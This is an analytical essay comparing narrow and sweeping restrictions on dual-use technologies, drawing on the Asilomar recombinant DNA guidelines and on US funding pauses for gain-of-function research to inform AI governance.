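# Narrow and Sweeping Restrictions on Dual-Use Technologies: The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI

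## What makes a restriction narrow or sweeping, and how to judge it

Dual-use technologies, such as nuclear physics, microbiology, cryptography and artificial intelligence (AI), have both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Since the Second World War, governments, and sometimes scientists acting before them, have tried to limit the harmful uses while keeping the beneficial ones, in two main ways. A narrow restriction limits listed items, experiments, recipients or capabilities and leaves the rest of the field free. A sweeping restriction halts or bans a whole field, activity or purpose. Proposals for AI draw on both. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) mentions calls for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, and for a moratorium (a temporary halt, voluntary or binding) on some areas of AI research, modelled on earlier appeals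 to suspend genetic engineering experiments. It is hard to establish whether the breadth of the older rules had anything to do with their success, partly because neither "dual-use" nor "narrow" has a clear boundary.

Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*), and every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. Technologies vary in distinguishability, the ease with which an outsider can tell the forbidden use from the permitted one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, and a net for clearing orbital debris closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. People also disagree about which uses are harmful. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues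 2023) gives the example of imaging satellites, which have many commercial uses, help verify arms treaties and also make weapons more accurate. A government may welcome greater accuracy in its own forces but fear it in an adversary's.

### Coverage, membership and duration

The drafters of a restriction must decide what it covers, whom it binds and how long it lasts. Calling the whole rule "narrow" or "sweeping" obscures these separate choices, since a rule can easily be narrow in one respect and sweeping in another.

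A restriction may cover only the items on a control list, a published list of goods, software or agents that need a licence or come under special rules. It may instead apply only above a numerical threshold. One of the plans that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) surveys would license AI development according to the amount of computation involved. A purpose-based ban covers anything intended for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is listed or exceeds a threshold. Treaty lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, and allows chemicals for medicine and research. The broadest rules ban an entire activity, such as exploding nuclear devices.

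Restrictions also differ in whom they bind. A funding agency can bind its grantees, a government can bind the people and firms under its jurisdiction, and a treaty binds the states that join it. Some rules last until they are repealed, while others lapse on a fixed date or when a condition is met. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add a separate distinction based on the stage at which a rule applies. Nonproliferation agreements block access to the underlying technology, while the land mine ban allows access to the technology but forbids making the weapon. Other agreements limit the number of weapons or regulate only their use in war.

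American policy on dangerous biology shows that a restriction can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. In July 2026 the White House released new rules on "gain-of-function" research, which alters a biological agent in ways that can make it more dangerous. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the rules replace oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on what the research might lead to. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that bring a project under the ban, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. This coverage is broad, since a project on any agent might qualify. But the ban applies to federal funding, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences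 Research* (2026), so it doesn't cover a laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy's duration is mixed. Under the U.S. Government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), an earlier suspension of such funding continues until the agencies have issued guidance and set up their reviews, and a standing rule then replaces it.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is nearly the opposite. It restricts information on only certain topics, but the restriction applies automatically, without an official having to classify the material first (the "born secret" doctrine), and it is still in force after eighty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the act as a precedent for restricting AI research. Wording can also make a restriction look broader than it is. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the treaties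 on land mines and cluster munitions forbid use "under any circumstances", but their definitions contain the exceptions that states needed in order to agree.

### Durability, evasion and enforcement cost

Durability is how long a restriction stays in force and keeps limiting what it was meant to limit. The dates are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether the rule still limits anything, and institutions can outlive their effect. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) sorted international economic organisations active since 1950 and found that about 52 percent were alive and functioning, about 10 percent were essentially dead and nearly 38 percent were "zombies" that merely endured. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) proposes telling these states apart by tracking an organisation's meetings and outputs over time and comparing both with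 its own past. If meetings continue while outputs dwindle, that usually points to stagnation. For a restriction, the equivalent outputs would be licences refused, inspections carried out, lists amended and grants stopped.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows that a treaty can stay in force after inspections stop. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The treaty has since expired (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). A simple count of its years in force would include more than three in which neither side could send inspectors to the other.

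Activity is still only a proxy. Gray herself warns that a busy organisation may achieve little, and that a dormant one may be keeping legal authority and expertise in reserve at low cost. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a better test. It defines a treaty's depth as how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a rule bans something nobody wanted, states can obey it perfectly for a century and its depth will still be roughly zero. Nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise, so the analyst has to estimate it from conditions at signing or from the trend beforehand. Downs and colleagues concede that both estimates are crude.

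Evasion means getting the restricted result anyway, whether by secret violation, relabelling, substitution, or moving to another country or funder. Evidence of secret violation comes from inspectors, defectors and prosecutions. The other routes may be legal, so finding them requires looking at what people did instead. The Hague delegates of 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used this loophole early in the First World War. States have often evaded export denials too, though more slowly. Gallagher and colleagues find that denials delayed determined states but rarely stopped them, and encouraged the targeted states to develop the technology at home. They also expect attempts to deny access to fail where a technology consists almost entirely of software. Open-weight AI models are a clear example, because anyone can download and run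 their trained parameters, and a later rule cannot recall the copies.

A restriction may have few recorded violations because parties obeyed it or because verification (checking compliance through inspections or other evidence) was poor. The count is therefore informative only if we also know roughly how likely violators were to be caught.

The burden of enforcing a rule includes the money and effort spent on monitoring and punishment, as well as the harmless work that the rule delays or prevents. Budgets and inspection schedules record some of the money and effort. Under START I, inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at certain facilities. Its successor, New START, dropped the practice, and Wasil and colleagues suggest expense as one reason. Inspectors may also learn things a country or company wants to keep secret, and budgets don't record that harm. The United States rejected a proposed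 method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information.

The lost work is harder to count than licence delays or cancelled grants, because an experiment that nobody proposed leaves no record. Infectious disease specialists told reporters that the 2026 rules could weaken preparedness for outbreaks (Infection Control Today, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). Their forecast was plausible, but no loss could be measured before the policy took effect. Such losses tend to grow as a technology's uses become harder to distinguish. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the qualitative judgement that the inseparability of military and economic AI is the most important barrier to AI arms control, because limits on one would also limit the other, causing a large loss of productivity.

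### Why the record is hard to read

There are few cases to compare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones outside the nuclear field since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Wasil and colleagues examine five agreements, and Vermeer examines four technologies, which he chose mainly because influential people were already invoking them as models for AI. That is a sensible reason to choose cases for a policy report, but cases chosen for their prominence make a poor sample. Vaynman and Volpe avoid this problem by classifying all twenty-four technologies that, by their criteria, modern states have armed themselves with, but twenty-four is still a small number for testing several competing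 explanations.

The historical record is also incomplete. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the convention that banned it. The treaty had no inspectors, and the world learned of the programme from defectors, so anyone who judged the convention before they spoke would have overrated it. People can also underestimate how often governments held back. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects technologies that governments considered and gave up, from radiological "death dust" to most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or contemplated. He argues that people remember weapons that appeared and treaties that collapsed, and hardly notice what nobody built. Governments dropped several of these projects over cost or internal quarrels, so his list can show that restraint was more common than people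 suppose, but not that rules produced it.

The most awkward difficulty is selection, because states choose which rules to accept and seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break. Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces. In their model of a tariff treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each gains by cheating while the other complies. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating would bring two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and beyond about 37 percent even permanent retaliation is not enough. Good compliance with shallow treaties therefore gives little reason to expect good compliance with deep ones.

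Researchers disagree about how much of the observed compliance selection explains. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) re-examined earlier findings on a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty, asking whether states complied because they had signed or because of whatever had led them to sign. The reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepted that the problem is real but challenged her statistical method and argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. That seems logically right, but it leaves open how much of each occurs in a given case.

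A simple count of whether narrow or sweeping restrictions lasted longer may mostly reflect how hard the problems they addressed were. Regulators may choose narrow rules where the danger is easy to isolate, and those rules then last because the problem was easy. Governments may accept total bans on technologies that few of them want. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many examples of successful arms control involve weapons that were not particularly effective.

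### Three expectations to test

Narrow rules might be expected to last because they leave most of a field open, so few researchers or firms have much to gain from evading them or lobbying against them. Gallagher and colleagues report that stricter trade controls provoke more opposition at home, among partners and in the target countries. The expectation would be weakened if narrow rules proved easy to sidestep by relabelling or substitution, or if lists of restricted items fell behind the technology and survived only as formalities.

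The opposing view is that total bans last because they are simple. "No gas" is easy to understand, and any use is a breach, whereas a rule that permits some uses invites argument over each one. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have largely succeeded, while early twentieth-century limits on submarines and air attack, which allowed some targets but not others, failed in wartime. They note exceptions, notably the complicated treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

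The same evidence can be used to support both of these expectations. The ban on permanently blinding lasers is total for the weapon it names but still lets armies use lasers that dazzle temporarily, and Scharre and Lamberth credit both its clarity and its narrow scope. Unless we record separately how much of the field a rule covers and whether it allows exceptions within that area, such a case can be counted for either expectation.

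The remaining expectation is that scope matters less than verification and incentives. On this view, states follow a rule when they can see that others are following it and when they would lose by breaking it, so a narrow rule without those conditions should fail about as readily as a broad one. Wasil and colleagues call verification essential, contrasting the inspected nuclear and chemical agreements with the uninspected biological one. But formal inspection cannot be the whole explanation. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas had no inspections, yet in the Second World War Germany never used gas against powers able to retaliate with it.

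## Graded safety rules for recombinant DNA, 1974 to 2026

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. This became much easier in the early 1970s, when biologists found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that fragments from two species can join by themselves. A researcher could splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that floats inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid into a bacterial cell. As the cell multiplied, it copied the frog gene too. Biologists call the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host.

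Researchers usually inserted recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain, K-12, that researchers generally believed could no longer survive outside the laboratory. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, microbiologists were less sure, and feared that altered K-12 might come into contact with the *E. coli* in a person's intestines and create a health hazard. The new genes might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or let them produce toxins or spread cancer. Many of the biochemists entering the field had never learned the procedures that protect researchers from infection by their experiments.

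Paul Berg, a geneticist at Stanford, had planned to test whether *E. coli* would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make cultured human cells cancerous. Colleagues objected, and he dropped the experiment in early 1972. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment, and Berg was "really shocked".

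### A pause on two types of experiment

By then Berg was chairing a US National Academy of Sciences committee on the hazards. In July 1974 its eleven members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked only that researchers carefully weigh any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

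The deferral was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or developed ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were acting on potential risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

This was a narrow moratorium with no penalties. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that scientists observed it universally, despite much grumbling. Her source is Berg, who naturally wanted the pause to have worked. The requests that shocked him do suggest that it stopped something people wanted to do, so it had some depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. But the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it, and the pause lasted only seven months.

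In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. The organisers doubted that the meeting would agree on anything and had not planned to hold a vote. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, alarmed the participants by describing the legal liability they might face if their research harmed anyone. Many also expected the government to step in if they did nothing. When participants insisted on voting, they backed the organisers' proposals overwhelmingly. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, voted against. Cohen later complained that people with contrary views had been afraid to express them, so the size of the majority is a little hard to interpret.

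### Matching containment to estimated risk

The conference replaced the pause with graded containment rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should proceed, provided that containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment consisted of barriers and procedures, such as safety cabinets and restricted access. Biological containment meant using hosts and vectors that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. The two could partly substitute for each other, so a well-tested weak host might justify a simpler laboratory.

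| Estimated risk | Main physical requirements | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Clearly weakened outside the laboratory |
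| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

Copying random fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli* required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector, because nobody could tell in advance what the fragments contained. The organisers also thought that warm-blooded animals were more likely than other creatures to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. The same experiment with frog DNA required only a low-risk laboratory and the safest host available, unless the frog made a dangerous product.

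The requirements fell once the researcher had fully characterised a mouse fragment. She could then use an ordinary vector in a moderate-risk laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors became available. If she had purified the DNA, knew what it did and could judge it non-toxic, she could use an ordinary vector in a low-risk laboratory. If the fragment contained a toxin gene, she was to defer the cloning. The organisers also deferred cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

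The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work of this kind, turned the scheme into detailed rules. Its advisory committee spent a year and a half on them, according to a 1976 account by Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers. The guidelines, which NIH issued on June 23, 1976, assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. They also prohibited some work for the time being, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. At first they applied only to NIH-funded researchers, who could lose their funding for violating them, but the other federal agencies that funded such research soon adopted them.

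Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, had reason to hurry. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements from Asilomar, while dissidents in several communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research locally. Peer pressure had apparently been enough to sustain a seven-month pause, but it was weakening after little more than a year of open-ended restrictions.

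### Thirty months to revise the guidelines

Fredrickson thought that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. They drew on too little advice from specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers were particularly annoyed that they needed NIH's approval before making any change to a project under way. NIH had promised to revise the rules frequently but had set no procedure for doing so, and its staff had no discretion to make even minor changes. The rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

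The advisory committee began drafting a revision in January 1977. NIH then held a two-day hearing, consulted more experts on viruses and plant diseases, and sent the text to the health department, where the secretary's staff reviewed it closely. A second hearing and 170 letters followed. Meanwhile, the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff tried to block an experiment intended to assess the risks. A court refused to stop that experiment in March 1978. As that suit suggests, precautionary rules can be hard to relax because the experiments needed to justify doing so may themselves look too risky to allow. Fredrickson similarly complains in the preface to his later memoir that the Asilomar restrictions hampered attempts to find out how large the risks were.

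The revised guidelines took effect at the start of 1979 and, for the first time, included a procedure for amending them. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for the US Congress, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in open session, and the director decided. NIH also exempted many experiments it now judged harmless, and the committee gained fourteen new members, six of whom were not biologists.

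NIH then loosened the rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of all studies, and allowed many investigators to notify a local biosafety committee instead of NIH. It lowered containment requirements again that November. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether. The exemption came thirty months after the new procedure began, about as long as the first revision alone had taken.

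David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, and a colleague wanted to go further and make the remaining rules a voluntary code without penalties. The committee declined, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of certain experiments.

The guidelines are now fifty years old, but most of the research they were meant to limit stayed restricted for only about six years. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee's original task was essentially complete by about 1982, with local institutions handling the remaining oversight. The committee went on to review gene therapy, in which doctors transfer recombinant DNA into patients. The original limits were short-lived, but the Asilomar organisers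 had intended the precautions to be strictest at the beginning and to change as evidence came in, so it would be odd to count the exemptions as a failure.

### What the restrictions cost

Walters also gave the best-known estimate of the delay. He judged that Asilomar and the NIH committee were unlikely to have set recombinant DNA research back by more than "2 or 3 years at the most". He gave no calculation, and as a former member he had some reason to think well of the committee. But in an interview that Grace quotes, Watson also remembered a delay of a couple of years, even though he had come to regard the whole exercise as a mistake.

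An overall figure can hide larger losses in particular lines of work, and some scientists had worried about such losses from the start. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, mainly about tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for a way to control cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He thought researchers should accept some risk themselves. Still, the restrictions did not delay the first products for long. Recombinant human insulin entered clinical trials in 1980.

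The rules took a lot of administrative work, even though NIH could in principle have issued them without any hearing. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978, while also running the agency. The public record of the decisions filled four volumes and more than 4,000 pages. Much of this effort went into arguing over how to make and change the rules rather than catching people who broke them.

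### Violations, industry and local rules

NIH punished at least one serious violation. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. An NIH investigation found that he had broken the guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. NIH could penalise him for work done abroad because he still depended on American public money.

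One case is weak evidence of how common violations were. Investigators described their own experiments, first to NIH and later mostly to local committees, so a careful violator might have gone unnoticed. But Walters gives a plausible reason to expect good compliance. Most funding for the field was federal, and researchers knew they could lose their grants for breaking the rules.

Companies had no such reason to comply, and the guidelines never bound them, but Johnson reports that most followed them anyway. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the committee, but this is hard to check, and Baltimore helped design the system. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals for review. Grace attributes the companies' behaviour to social pressure and commercial incentives, and adds that they had more money than universities to spend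 on safety. NIH also had a limited ability to protect trade secrets in the proposals it received, which probably discouraged companies from disclosing everything.

Members of Congress tried to close this gap by law, introducing twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. The proposals ranged from licensing researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products also reduced interest in a ban. A narrower bill in 1980, which would only have required people outside the NIH system to notify the government of their work, also failed. The threat of legislation may still have done some good. Grace finds that many scientists accepted limits on their own work largely to keep outsiders from imposing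 worse ones.

Some local governments did legislate, the best-known being Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1976 the city council halted research that required the stricter levels of containment and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board recommended letting the work resume under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards, and the council wrote this into an ordinance in early 1977. A temporary halt on a broad class of research thus gave way to graded rules, much as the scientists' own pause had two years earlier. Fredrickson feared that such ordinances would produce different rules in every town, and called this "Balkanization" one of the most serious threats of the period. The NIH guidelines gave cities a ready-made standard to adopt, which probably helped prevent this.

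### Whether the rules would have held against a real danger

Recombinant DNA research turned out to be safe, at least with respect to accidents. Berg wrote in 2004 that researchers had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The rules may have lasted because there was so little danger to control. Each new piece of evidence favoured relaxing them, so the people bound by them wanted the same changes that the evidence supported. If the evidence had shown greater danger, NIH would have had to tighten limits on a field with growing commercial value.

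Walters and Berg reply that nobody could have known this in 1975, and that caution was reasonable given what people did know. Their reply defends the decision to act but doesn't show that the rules would have worked, and Grace is more doubtful about that. She argues that NIH could have responded to bad news by moving an experiment into a stricter category or the forbidden one. But she isn't sure that the Asilomar scientists would have shut down a large part of their own field on a suspicion of moderate danger. Robert Pollack, who had objected to Berg's original experiment, admitted that he would probably have rationalised away the same concern about his own work. Several of the organisers noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

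The containment was also weaker than its designers thought. Microbiologists had disabled some of the special *E. coli* strains by removing a gene for making a nutrient, expecting the bacteria to starve outside the laboratory. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later tested this and found the disabled bacteria could survive by feeding on the contents of ruptured wild bacteria.

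How much this matters depends on the kind of accident. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions remove half of the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. Graded containment is therefore reasonable for frequent, recoverable accidents, but preventing an irreversible one depends almost entirely on forbidding the experiments that could cause it.

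Critics also object that Asilomar left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, two subjects that Baltimore excluded when he opened the conference. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. One working group did urge governments to adopt a treaty prohibiting altered microbes for military purposes. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference. In 1982 the NIH committee decided against its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the convention already covered it. Scientists in the secret Soviet weapons programme still used recombinant methods. American funding rules could not have applied to Soviet laboratories, but the omission of weapons means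 that the good safety record concerns only accidents.

The complaint that the public had too little say applies more to the conference than to what came later. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, argued that the participants mostly assessed experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial and other uses. Berg and Baltimore answer that sticking to scientific questions made agreement possible, and Berg adds that the many journalists present kept the meeting from looking secretive. Fredrickson evidently thought this was not enough, and he insisted on a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. The 1978 reforms then brought more outsiders onto the committee. Public participation made the rules easier to defend, but the consultations also helped keep outdated restrictions in place until 1979.

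Other conditions may explain the good compliance better than the narrowness of the rules does. The field was small, a few agencies funded most of the research, and few companies were involved yet. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now because competition and commercial pressure are more intense.

### NIH's 2026 draft policy

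In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. Oversight now depends mainly on technique, because the existing guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They do not cover a laboratory that grows an unmodified disease-causing microbe, though other rules may. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would instead cover research on biohazards in general, meaning laboratory work with a known or potential risk to human health that involves natural pathogens, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease), or genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including experiments that NIH does not fund.

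The same draft would loosen the rules for low-risk work. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with it, the whole local committee must currently review research. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve several kinds of lower-risk research, such as work with well-characterised cell lines. Local committees could also lower the containment for modified microbes of moderate risk, but a first request to lower it for the most dangerous groups would still go to NIH. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants or plant pathogens that don't cause human disease.

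Institutions would no longer have to send NIH reports of minor incidents, such as an animal bite that occurs in a low-containment laboratory and needs only first aid. But they would have to post every incident report on a public website. At present, people can obtain the reports through freedom of information requests.

NIH accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and appears not to have published a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the existing guidelines still apply. NIH also asked for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, where the failed bills of the 1970s would have made compliance mandatory.

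## Funding pauses and bans on gain-of-function research

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA mostly concern how a laboratory should contain an experiment. Since the 2010s, American officials have also had to decide whether some experiments on dangerous microbes should receive public funding. Their first funding pause, in 2014, covered three kinds of virus. By July 2026, they had adopted a funding ban that can apply to almost any microbe.

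Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, means changing an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Only a small part is contentious. In 2016 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent microbe, which might cause a pandemic. Scientists do this work to learn which changes would make a virus more dangerous, in case the same changes occur in nature.

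The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has struggled to define which experiments count as gain-of-function research. The definition in its report *High Risk Research* (2026) covers any change to a microorganism's traits that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. This includes experiments on a vaccine that would spread by itself among wild animals and protect them from Ebola, even though the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach humans. GAO also notes that some laboratory changes may look the same as natural variation. An inspector examining a microbe could not always tell whether it had been altered in a laboratory, so oversight depends heavily on researchers' predictions about experiments they have not yet done.

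### From a voluntary halt to a government pause

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them, and the experiments suggested that it might evolve to do so. The first argument was about publishing the two papers that described the work. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen colleagues recommended publishing them with some details removed. That compromise proved unworkable, so the choice was to publish in full or not at all. Both papers came out in 2012.

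Meanwhile the bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped work to allow time for debate and did not resume until January 2013, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, the halt covered a narrow line of work, but this time the government wrote the rules that followed. Its 2012 and 2014 policies on "dual-use research of concern" required extra review for certain types of experiment with listed agents and toxins (fifteen in the 2014 policy).

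Accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research prompted the funding pause. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed they had killed. A month later, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. In its answers to questions about the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) said these incidents had made it reconsider the balance of risks and benefits.

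From October 2014, the government released no new money for projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials chose these viruses because they spread through the air and might cause a pandemic. The pause did not apply to computer modelling, work on isolated genes or tests of natural strains, unless researchers expected the tests to strengthen the virus. The government required contractors to stop work already under way but only asked existing grantees to do so. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

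NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Seven later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025), leaving 11. Some of the affected laboratories kept their grants; for two influenza projects, NIH redirected the money to other work within the same awards.

The government planned to finish its review within twelve months, but the pause lasted more than three years for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. This narrow moratorium outlasted its schedule with little public resistance, though it involved so few projects that few people were affected.

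### Four reviews in seven years

HHS ended its pause in December 2017 by adopting a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). If a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the funding agency had to refer it to a group within HHS. To count as a potential pandemic pathogen, a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. An enhanced one was a pathogen that alteration had made more transmissible or virulent. No other department set up such a process, although the White House had recommended one for all agencies that funded this research.

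The group reviewed four projects in all, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. Two were the influenza projects whose funding NIH had redirected. The group approved both with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIH released the funds in 2019. The group rejected the work on enhanced pathogens in the other two projects, which reached it in 2019 and 2024. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. HHS has not published the rejected proposals.

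The total of four may understate the framework's effect. A committee at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funded this work, screened proposals first. If a proposal seemed to need departmental review, the researchers could go ahead with the review, change or drop the relevant experiments, or submit something else. Researchers who dropped an experiment at this stage were not counted. The low total could mean that the rule rarely applied, that it deterred people, or that officials missed cases.

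GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gave some reason to suspect missed cases. HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so officials could read it differently, and the department could not be sure that it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended a standard and more openness about who did the reviews and how they applied the criteria. HHS had acted on neither recommendation by December 2025. The 2026 report added that HHS gave other federal bodies figures on its higher-risk projects but did not share them more widely. The department usually acted on criticism of laboratory safety. Over a decade, GAO had made 58 recommendations on the subject, and HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of them.

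GAO also found a weakness in rules that apply only to listed pathogens. A separate federal programme regulates who may possess or transfer certain "select agents". HHS was reluctant to add the virus that causes Covid-19 because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced inspections and paperwork during the pandemic. The law let the department waive those duties for only 60 days. In November 2021 it instead listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus. This spared hospitals and testing laboratories the burden but left most research on the Covid-19 virus outside the programme.

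### The dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan

The best-known claim that work escaped review concerns an NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. After Covid-19 appeared, critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the project and that the P3CO group should have reviewed it. NIH concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for either.

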